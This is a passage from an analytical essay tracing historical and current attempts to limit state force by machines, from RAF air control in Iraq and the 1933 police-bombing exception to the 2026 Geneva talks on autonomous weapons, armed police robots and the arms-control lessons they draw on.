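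Britain had 420,000 men in Iraq at the end of the First World War, according to Corum's *Air Control*. By August 1919 the garrison had fallen to 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops, but it still cost more than the government wanted to pay. In February 1920 Winston Churchill, then minister for both the army and the air force, asked Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), whether he would take responsibility for controlling the country. Churchill thought that aircraft armed with gas bombs might hold it with as few as 14,000 troops, according to Omissi's *British Air Power and Colonial Control in Iraq* (1990). Trenchard's staff proposed ten squadrons, with soldiers mainly to guard the airfields. The RAF was less than two years old and the other services wanted to absorb it, so Trenchard badly needed a peacetime role for it.

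A revolt broke out that summer, mainly over British taxation. At its height about 131,000 tribesmen took part, perhaps half of them with modern rifles. Britain had some 60,000 troops in the country and sent 29,000 more. Suppressing the revolt cost £40 million and left 1,040 imperial soldiers dead or missing and an estimated 8,450 Iraqis dead. General Aylmer Haldane, the commander in Iraq, had found aircraft very useful for reconnaissance and supporting his troops. But he denied that aircraft alone could force determined rebels to submit.

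The cost of the revolt still made Trenchard's offer more attractive. In March 1922 Churchill told Parliament that Britain could not have stayed in Iraq and Palestine if they had kept costing £30 million a year. He credited the savings to "a policy of air power and local forces" (Hansard, 1922). On 1 October 1922 the RAF took command of all British forces in Iraq, the first time an airman had directed all military operations in a country.

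The government later gave Parliament these yearly figures, which Hansard also printed. Troop numbers are for 1 April, costs are for the financial year beginning that day, and the British column includes Indian troops and locally recruited levies.

| Year | RAF squadrons | British infantry battalions | Iraqi army battalions | Cost to Britain (£ million) | Cost to Iraq (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
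| 1921 | 5 | 43 | Not given | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| 1922 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| 1923 | 8 | 13 | 3 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 1924 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 1925 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1926 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 1927 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 5 | 2 | 7 | Not given | Not given |

Britain's costs fell by about 90% in six years, but aircraft explain only part of the drop. The monthly cost of the garrison had already fallen from £2.25 million in March 1921 to £500,000 in March 1922, according to Hansard (1922), six months before the RAF took over. Much of that saving came from sending home the army that had put down the revolt, though Churchill might not have dared to withdraw it so quickly without the promise of air control.

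Local soldiers also replaced many of the British and Indian ones. The total number of infantry battalions rose from 12 in 1924 to 14 in 1926. In the 1926–27 estimates in Hansard, the air force accounted for about five-sixths of the money Britain set aside for its own and Indian forces in Iraq. But 10 of the country's 13 infantry battalions were Iraqi troops or levies. Corum writes that India paid for the Indian soldiers, which would make the savings partly an illusion, but the government's figures for Britain's costs included the cost of those soldiers.

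### How bombing kept order

The army had traditionally punished a rebellious tribe by marching to its main village, burning houses and crops, and killing anyone who resisted. Aircraft could do similar damage within hours. The RAF boasted in an early paper that four or five aeroplanes could practically wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of the people there. It expected that after a few such attacks, the threat alone would be enough. Churchill claimed that the mere sight of aeroplanes had repeatedly prevented disorder.

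Small disputes often ended quickly. After three Iraqi policemen were killed in the Afaj district in April 1924, the RAF took what a minister called "slight air action" and the leaders of the tribes responsible surrendered (Hansard 1924). The RAF also bombed tribes that refused to pay their taxes. Officials in London thought this heavy-handed, but Britain's high commissioner in Iraq regarded non-payment as defiance.

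In 1924 James Thomas, the colonial secretary in a new Labour government, complained that he would struggle to defend heavy casualties in Parliament. The RAF rewrote its guidance to promise warnings before attacks, so that people could leave before it destroyed their houses. It often gave none, at least on India's north-west frontier. It also claimed to hit individual houses, although 102 of the 182 bombs it dropped there in November 1928 missed the villages altogether. Its crews sometimes attacked friendly villages by mistake. One officer who served on the frontier in the 1930s recalled that he was allowed to bomb any assembly of ten people after a warning, and that when he once found nine, he decided this was close enough and "blew them up".

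### What aircraft could not do

Aircraft could punish a village, but they could not patrol a town or search a house, and they were vulnerable on the ground. When an MP asked Churchill whether the air force could defend its own aerodromes, he said he preferred to have some infantry there. He also wanted soldiers to keep order in Baghdad. *The Legacy of Air Control*, a thesis on the Iraqi scheme, counts armoured cars, local levies and intelligence gathering, as well as bombing, as essential parts of it.

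Determined rebels were much harder to defeat than tribes that had raided a caravan. The RAF bombed the town of Sheikh Mahmud, a Kurdish leader, for several months with no noticeable effect on his supporters' morale. His men hid their camps and moved at night. Aircraft, soldiers and police needed three years of combined operations to drive him into exile. When he returned in 1930, the Iraqi army sent two mounted columns after him, and the British forbade bombing villages because it would win him support. A campaign against another Kurdish leader in 1931–32 needed three battalions, a battery of artillery and 200 police, as well as aircraft.

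The limits of air control were even clearer in Palestine. During the Arab revolt of 1936–39, Arthur Harris, the RAF commander there, wanted to drop a large bomb on every village that "speaks out of turn". The army refused and brought in thousands more troops. Much of the fighting was in towns, where bombing would have killed many bystanders, and foreign newspapers would have heard about it.

Air control therefore reduced, but did not eliminate, Britain's dependence on people who could refuse orders. A few hundred airmen, who lived on guarded bases and saw their targets from the air, could do work that had once taken columns of infantry. Lionel Charlton, the RAF's chief staff officer in Iraq, criticised the policy and resigned his post after seeing bombing victims in a local hospital, but the bombing continued. The levies were harder to replace. In the north the British recruited most of them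 from the Assyrians, a Christian minority who had reason to want British protection. If the levies and Iraqi police had stopped cooperating in large numbers, Britain would have had to send back the infantry it had withdrawn. Machines that could patrol streets and search houses would have reduced Britain's dependence on their cooperation too.

### The police-bombing clause of 1933

The British draft of March 1933, a plan for general disarmament, would have limited Britain, France, the United States and several other powers to 500 military aeroplanes each, and asked a permanent commission to look for a way to abolish military aircraft. Because a government could disguise an army as a police force, the draft counted police as soldiers if they had machine guns, military training, or enough transport and signalling equipment to fight as a unit, but it applied no such test to police bombing.

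The Press Association's *Aerial Bombing* reports that delegates at the Geneva disarmament conference responded sarcastically when they discussed the exception in May. Some suggested that Britain wanted to reserve bombing for a country's own citizens, and others wondered why remote regions should enjoy these fruits of civilisation when people nearer the capital could not. In the House of Commons, George Lansbury, the leader of the opposition, asked whether the government would keep the exception even if that wrecked the conference. Stanley Baldwin, answering for the government, declined to consider "so hypothetical a question" (Hansard, 1933).

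The exception's defenders mainly cited cost and casualties. Harold Balfour, a Conservative MP, said that bombing was the only economical way for Britain to meet its obligations in some territories, and that returning to ground warfare would kill more people. Ground expeditions had been brutal and were more dangerous for British troops, but the RAF had learned to report casualties from its attacks vaguely, so nobody could properly compare the two methods. Another MP who supported the policy said that attacks on territories Britain neither administered nor policed should be called "preventive bombing" rather than "police bombing".

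The exception would also have weakened the ban between states. Britain would have had to keep bombers, trained crews and factories to bomb tribesmen in India, and it could have used all of them in a European war. Other governments could have claimed the same need. The peace treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to have an air force, but in June 1933 Robert Bernays, a Liberal MP, pointed out that Germany had just announced plans to build police aeroplanes (Hansard, 1933).

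Police bombing was not the only reason the conference failed. Germany walked out in October 1933 in a dispute over equal armaments, and the talks never recovered. But the exemption outlasted the British draft. Time reported that in 1934 Arthur Henderson, the conference president, took a new plan to Paris that still allowed police bombing in frontier regions such as north-west India and Morocco. By naming Morocco, he offered France the same exemption there that Britain wanted in India.

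### Does other law fill the gap?

Weapons treaties leave out the police partly because other law already limits what police may do. On paper, this law is stricter than the law of war. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, but a police officer may normally kill only to protect someone's life. Police forces also have a reason, not shared by armies, to use expanding bullets, which are less likely to pass through their target and hit a bystander.

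The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which more than 170 countries have joined. It forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily, even in an emergency. It also protects peaceful assembly, but governments may restrict that right in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A committee of experts reviews governments' conduct but cannot compel them to change it. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The covenant deals with how governments treat people but does not limit the equipment they buy, so a government could build a large force of armed machines without breaking it.

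Under United Nations principles adopted in 1990, police may use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and governments must not punish officers who refuse unlawful orders to use force. The principles are not a treaty, although courts and police forces often follow them. Protecting officers who refuse does little to prevent unlawful force if machines have taken over their work.

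International courts can do more, but only while they have jurisdiction over the government. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to use gas in the Moscow theatre siege, but found that Russia had planned the rescue badly and failed to investigate it properly. In 2022 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, expelled Russia for invading Ukraine. The court cannot hear complaints about anything Russia has done since that September.

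National law is the strongest of these protections where judges are independent and the police obey their rulings. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the armed forces from enforcing domestic law without authority from the Constitution or Congress. But the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against a rebellion or serious unrest, and the president largely decides when that is necessary. A legislature can also repeal the limits it has set.

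When a government controls the courts, national law may protect the people who give the orders. In August 2013, Egyptian security forces killed at least 817 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo, by Human Rights Watch's count. Egypt had joined the covenant three decades earlier. Its courts later convicted hundreds of protesters, but no officer is known to have stood trial for the killings. In 2018, parliament passed a law allowing the president to give senior commanders immunity for actions in the period after the 2013 coup.

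A weapons treaty that covers domestic use may not stop a determined government either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, yet its air force dropped sarin, a nerve gas, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and killed dozens of people. Still, outside investigators identified the gas and blamed the government, and in 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights. They did not have to argue about whether the victims were rioters, rebels or enemy soldiers, because the convention banned using sarin against any of them.

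Foreign suppliers can also impose limits that do not depend on the buyer's courts. Since 2006 the European Union has banned exports of equipment that it considers useful only for execution or torture, such as belts that give prisoners electric shocks. A similar rule could stop companies from selling armed police robots to abusive governments, but it would not affect a government that built its own or found another seller.

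## Current attempts to limit armed robots and autonomous weapons

Governments, cities and companies are now trying to limit autonomous weapons and armed police robots. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each one, which removes the person who could refuse to fire. Most armed police robots are remote-controlled, so an officer still decides whether to use force, but does so while watching through a camera, out of danger.

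Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons in war since 2013. The rules on armed police robots come mostly from American cities and states and from the companies that make the machines.

### Thirteen years of talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its members held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. At the 2021 review conference, members agreed only to "intensify" their efforts, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity.

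The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so countries that want a treaty have had much more success there. In 2023, 164 countries supported its first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC. The heads of the ICRC and the United Nations jointly called for a treaty by 2026. But the Assembly's resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate.

Later in 2023, the convention's members asked the expert group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch government, whose ambassador chaired the group, welcomed the group's first three-year mandate as a chance to concentrate on a text. In September 2025, 42 countries said the chair's draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

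The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this leaves unclear which components belong to the weapon. In a network of sensors and computers, one device may find a target, another confirm it and a third strike it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next.

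The description also excludes weapons when the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks. A machine that could only injure or confine people would also be excluded, because the description requires loss of life.

The experts recommended that armies keep these weapons under responsible human command and limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. They also recommended that armies be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and guard against operators trusting the machine too much. The experts did not agree on any bans. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the United Nations and the ICRC want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot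 predict, and those that target people. The second ban would matter more for robotic enforcement, because a government using armed robots to clear a square would be targeting people.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), and China abstained.

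The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for the next stage. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed two years.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
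| Schialer | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also thought autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia maintained that the existing law of war covered autonomous weapons, according to Jurist. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

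Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold describes how the wording changed through the last night. He works for Lex International, an organisation that favours a treaty. On Friday afternoon the delegates were considering a "framework protocol", a term few seemed to understand. This became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning, the draft text would have had the group "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and the group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

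The change of verb matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that treaty five years later. The supporters of a binding agreement lost more when delegates removed the word "protocol" and any mention of prohibitions. The new mandate still goes further than the old one, since the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements. In 2028 they must also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, but they too work by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block that recommendation.

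The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law described it as "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International.

A report is due in 2028, but a treaty would take longer. Governments would have to adopt a protocol, and twenty of them would have to accept it before it took effect. The blinding-laser protocol took almost three years to go from adoption to taking effect. At the same pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons adopted in 2028 would bind no one until about 2031, eighteen years after the talks began.

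### What armies were already using

Some autonomous weapons are older than the talks on limiting them. In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Several navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would react too slowly.

There is less evidence of machines choosing human targets. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before. It said the drones included a Turkish model, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone while operating without that link.

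In Ukraine, electronic jamming has given both sides a strong reason to automate. A jammed drone loses contact with its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres, so engineers added software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Most such drones would fall outside the Geneva description because a person still chooses the target. But a drone that can follow a chosen vehicle needs only another software change to select one itself.

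This helps to explain why official warnings seem to disagree. In 2026 the ICRC wrote in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that such weapons are "already a reality". In August its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and António Guterres said the world was "dangerously close" to crossing the line into autonomous targeting of humans, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Both statements can be true if armies already let machines attack radars, missiles and perhaps vehicles, but do not routinely let them target people. Outsiders would struggle to know when that changed, because they can seldom tell from a wrecked drone whether a person or a program picked its target.

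The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) urges governments to set limits before battlefield practice becomes the accepted standard. Natalie Nunn, the lawyer who wrote it, adds that autonomous weapons would be harder to remove afterwards than land mines, because soldiers can map and clear a minefield, whereas targeting software spreads through many weapons and supply chains. Governments are already too late to limit weapons that attack equipment before they are deployed, but may still have time to limit those that target people.

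### Armed robots in police hands

In July 2016 police in Dallas cornered a man who had shot five officers dead. They attached an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and killed him. It was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. The officers improvised, and no specific rule allowed or forbade what they did.

A California law passed in 2021 requires police to get approval from local elected officials for military equipment, including robots. San Francisco's police had 17 robots, none of them armed. While the city was drafting its policy, Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence forbidding the use of robots for force against any person. The police replaced it with one that allowed lethal force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. They were considering explosives rather than guns for this purpose.

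The board approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022, after adding a requirement that one of a few senior officers authorise each use. After protests, the supervisors reversed themselves on 6 December, also by eight votes to three. They banned lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. The board can lift the ban by another vote, but without the state law there might have been no public vote. Police in nearby Oakland had discussed a robot armed with a shotgun that autumn under the same law, and dropped the idea once it became public.

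Most state laws on armed robots deal with drones. Virginia forbids its state and local agencies to use armed drones, with narrow exceptions. North Dakota's legislators considered a similar ban in 2015, but after police lobbying they prohibited only lethal weapons, which left officers free to fit drones with tear gas or stun guns. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have banned weapons on robots generally, with exceptions for the military and bomb squads. Boston Dynamics, a local robot maker, supported the bill, but it did not pass that session.

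In 2018, the U.S. Congress banned flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration permits it. This restrains private owners and local police more than the federal government, which grants the permission. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes, but does not ban armed robots. It also exempts military and national-security uses.

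Some governments already use remote-controlled weapons on crowds. In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had placed remote-controlled guns above Al-Aroub, a Palestinian refugee camp in the occupied West Bank, and that the guns had fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at young protesters. Soldiers aimed and fired the guns with the help of tracking software. Their consent was still needed, but a few soldiers behind screens could do work that had once put many face to face with the crowd.

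### What the suppliers will not sell

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also agreed to review customers' plans where possible, but said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells four-legged robots to armed forces, did not sign. Another company had shown a Ghost Robotics machine carrying a rifle the year before.

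The pledge is hard to enforce once a robot leaves the factory. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, signed it. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia, and observers thought it looked like a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. The observers and Unitree could both be right, because an army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and mount its own gun.

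AI developers have loosened some of their limits on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic supplied the US military but continued to exclude two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Those exclusions led to an open dispute in 2026. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two exclusions. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI models are not reliable enough to run them, so a better model might remove his objection. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use the company's models for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

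On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure intended for suppliers an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

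The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army operates. But the law it offered as the limit contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard when other suppliers are willing to sell. A government can also run openly released models on its own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do or switch them off.

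### Who has to obey

| Limit | Who must obey it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on lethal robots | City police | The Board of Supervisors |
| Virginia's ban on armed drones | State and local agencies | The state legislature |
| The 2018 ban on armed drones | Operators without a permit | The aviation agency, case by case, or Congress |
| The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons | The US armed forces | The Pentagon's own leaders |
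| The robot makers' pledge | The six companies | Each company |
| An AI supplier's contract terms | The customer, during the contract | The two parties, or a customer who changes supplier |
| A future Geneva protocol | Countries that accept it | Any of them, by withdrawing |

None of these attempts would stop the American government from building an armed robot for its own federal police. States and cities generally cannot control how federal officers carry out their lawful duties. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it applies only to the armed forces. It also does not ban autonomous weapons, and it lets a senior official waive its review in urgent cases. Congress could pass a stronger law that courts would enforce, and so could other countries' legislatures, although such a law is least likely where the ruler controls the legislature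 and the courts.

A Geneva protocol would legally bind only the countries that accepted it, and it probably wouldn't cover ordinary policing because the convention excludes riots. Some supporters now want to negotiate elsewhere, and Nunn points out that governments got the 1997 land-mine ban this way. Doing so would remove the American and Russian veto, but it couldn't make either country join. In 2025, several European governments moved to leave the land-mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines back.

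A new forum could at least take up the domestic use of these weapons. At the General Assembly's informal consultations in New York in May 2025, delegates discussed human rights as well as the law of war, but they did not start drafting a treaty. Most of the governments that want a treaty have focused on the use of these weapons in war.

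## How robotic enforcement differs from the earlier technologies

The case for limiting robotic enforcement early rests largely on history. Governments have restrained dangerous weapons before, so perhaps they can do it again. That argument needs five premises:

1. People can foresee the danger well enough to write a rule.
2. Those who must consent to the rule will do so.
3. Somebody can see when a government breaks it.
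4. The rule survives once the machines prove useful.
5. The rule covers a government's use of force at home.

No earlier ban met all five conditions. The Biological Weapons Convention applies at home but has no inspectors. The blinding-laser protocol came early but does not cover riots. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest, because it has inspectors and forbids governments to use nerve gas on their own people. But governments agreed on it late, 78 years after the gas attacks of 1915.

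### Bombs, germs and robots

| | Atomic bomb, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Robotic enforcement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Uranium | None | None |
| Makers | Governments | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian uses of the technology | Few as yet | Medicine, vaccines, brewing | Factory work, inspection, traffic duty |
| Converting civilian equipment | Months to years | Fairly quick, with the same tanks | New software and a weapon |
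| Visibility | Large plants and test explosions | Easy to hide | Machines visible, software hidden |
| Shock | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None on that scale | None so far |
| Who is threatened | Foreign rivals | Mainly foreign rivals | The government's own people |

In 1946, an international authority could have restrained every atomic programme by controlling uranium. Robots have no comparable ingredient, because their motors, batteries, cameras and chips also go into many other products. According to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. China accounted for about 78% of the 2026 shipments.

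Some of these machines already do police work. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, describes a patrol robot that a Chinese company and the local traffic authorities developed from the company's DR02 humanoid. The software can also be repurposed. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) points out that customers can adapt general-purpose AI models for many uses, including military ones. To arm a robot, though, someone also has to fit a weapon, supply ammunition and keep both working. Companies may also exaggerate their progress. Foundation, a San Francisco robot maker, moved from factory work to military work and claimed battlefield deployments and Pentagon contracts, but Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that experts dispute those claims and federal records cast doubt on them.

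In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed how AI differs from early nuclear technology. Private companies lead its development, much of the knowledge is public, the barriers to entry are lower and verification is harder. These four differences also apply to robots, but three other items on the list need changing to fit them.

Zaidi and Dafoe thought the risk of AI accidents was harder to grasp than the danger of a bomb, but deliberate repression by robots is easy to picture. They also saw no limit to AI's strategic value, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. Robotic enforcement does have such a limit, since a ruler with enough machines to put down any likely revolt gains little from more, but that limit comes too late to prevent repression. They described the great powers as less directly opposed than in 1946, an advantage that has since shrunk. CIGI's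 *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that both the United States and China are abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI in war.

### Writing a rule before the machines exist

Only a few physicists understood the danger of an atomic bomb in 1939, while anyone can imagine a machine firing into a crowd. The difficulty with robots is defining what to ban. A ban on armed humanoids would not cover drones and gun towers, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a thousand remotely piloted drones controlled by ten loyal operators.

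The Biological Weapons Convention covered unknown microbes by banning them according to purpose. That approach would not work for robotic enforcement, because every government would say its robots were there to keep public order, which is a lawful purpose. A better rule might require a police officer to approve each use of force and limit how many machines one officer may supervise, whatever the machines look like.

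A rule that only counts people may not secure real oversight. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that human oversight of AI-assisted targeting often exists in name only, because operators trust the machine too readily, cannot see how it works and are under pressure to go along with it. The rule would therefore also have to give officers enough time to judge and protection if they refuse, both of which are harder to measure than a headcount.

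Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology say that peaceful and dangerous uses were easy to tell apart for atomic energy but are not for AI. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that the nuclear line was itself negotiated, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw it. The reply is fair, but nuclear negotiators could define the line using a physical measure, the enrichment of uranium. For robots, the nearest equivalent may be the number of machines per officer.

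Hiroshima also persuaded governments that the danger was real. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them point out that there is no similar agreement about the risks of AI. Küsters and Conradie report that AI-assisted targeting has already contributed to deaths in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Outsiders, however, can seldom tell how far the software was responsible and how far the commander was. The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded without a shock like Hiroshima. Waiting for a clearer shock from robotic enforcement would be risky, because the first massacre by police robots might also show other rulers that the machines work.

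### Who would have to agree

The Baruch Plan needed Stalin's agreement, but Nixon could renounce germ weapons without waiting for other countries because the United States had little use for them. A legislature could also restrict police robots on its own, because keeping armed robots off a country's streets does not make the country easier to invade.

The government that would have to agree to limits is also the one that would gain from the machines. Scharre and Lamberth note that people in power have often tried to control weapons that threatened the existing order, such as crossbows and early firearms. Robotic enforcement would strengthen whoever is already in power, so the same motive works against restraint. The main danger is a ruler who plans to abuse the machines, and such a ruler will not accept limits.

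A government can bind its successors, and a party that expects to lose an election has good reason to do so rather than leave its opponents a police force that never refuses an order. Police officers and soldiers may also resist machines that take their jobs and make rulers less dependent on human officers. These motives are strong only while elections and officers' cooperation still matter, which is an argument for acting soon.

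Military robots make restraint harder, because a government could send robots built for a foreign war into its own cities, and few countries would give up useful military robots unless others did too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, since fully autonomous forces could fight without compassion. This concern could give rivals a common interest in limiting military robots, but it gives them much less reason to care how the other side treats its own citizens.

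### Seeing a breach

Large plants and test explosions could reveal an atomic programme, while the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden. A robot police force would be easy to see once it was working, because people would have to see the robots to be frightened by them, but the preparations would be much harder to detect.

Even robots on open sale are difficult to count. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide, and an industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a higher count. The largest figure is more than twice the smallest, although the sources may have used different definitions of a humanoid. Inspectors looking for armed police robots would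 face the same problem, and the government would also be trying to hide the robots from them.

The warning time might also be shorter. Turning denatured atomic fuel into bombs would usually have taken a year or more. A government with thousands of patrol robots and a stockpile of compatible weapons might need only weeks to arm them.

Some of the works that Hatz reviews propose controlling advanced computer chips the way uranium is controlled. That might slow the training of the most capable AI models, but it would probably not stop a police robot. The Hangzhou marathon robot's computer performs 275 trillion operations a second, a speed that a single commercial module can supply.

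Inspections would be more practical if they covered things a software update cannot change, such as weapon mounts, ammunition and the police payroll. A government replacing its officers with robots would eventually stop paying them, and a legislature that controls the budget could notice. Using domestic auditors would also ease the trade-off between transparency and security that made Stalin wary of inspectors, because they would not report to a foreign military. But they would need protection from the government they were auditing.

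### Once the machines are useful

Nobody yet knows how useful police robots will be. The manufacturer SUPCON says its 15 traffic robots in Hangzhou have issued more than 170,000 warnings since May and helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line offences by over 40%. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that Reuters could not confirm these figures. The robots have no guns and cannot arrest anyone. They work without remote control, but police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. SUPCON had nearly 50 robots in about eight cities by August and expected almost 200 by the end of the year.

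Singapore plans to deploy humanoids alongside its police and other security officers by 2028, for both dangerous and routine tasks (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). American experience is less encouraging. *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) counts at least 21 security-robot systems in the past decade and, as its title suggests, describes a decline. The US Army is running a competition to find military uses for humanoids, but Terrill (2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*) thinks mass production of robot soldiers is still far off.

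Governments accepted the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons at a similar stage, and the leading air powers dropped it when aircraft improved. The ban on using gas lasted better, even though gas has some military value because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime far more than international disapproval does. Demonstrators have no robots of their own with which to retaliate, so a ban on robotic enforcement would lack the deterrent that helped to keep gas off the battlefield.

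A narrow rule might still survive because the police would give up little. They could keep robots that direct traffic, enter burning buildings or defuse bombs, and lose only armed machines controlled by too few officers. Armies accepted a similar compromise when they gave up blinding lasers and kept laser rangefinders. However, a government could later arm the large fleets of unarmed robots that the rule allowed. A ban on all police robots would make a breach easier to detect early, but it would be much harder to defend after robots had saved a few officers' lives.

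### Force at home

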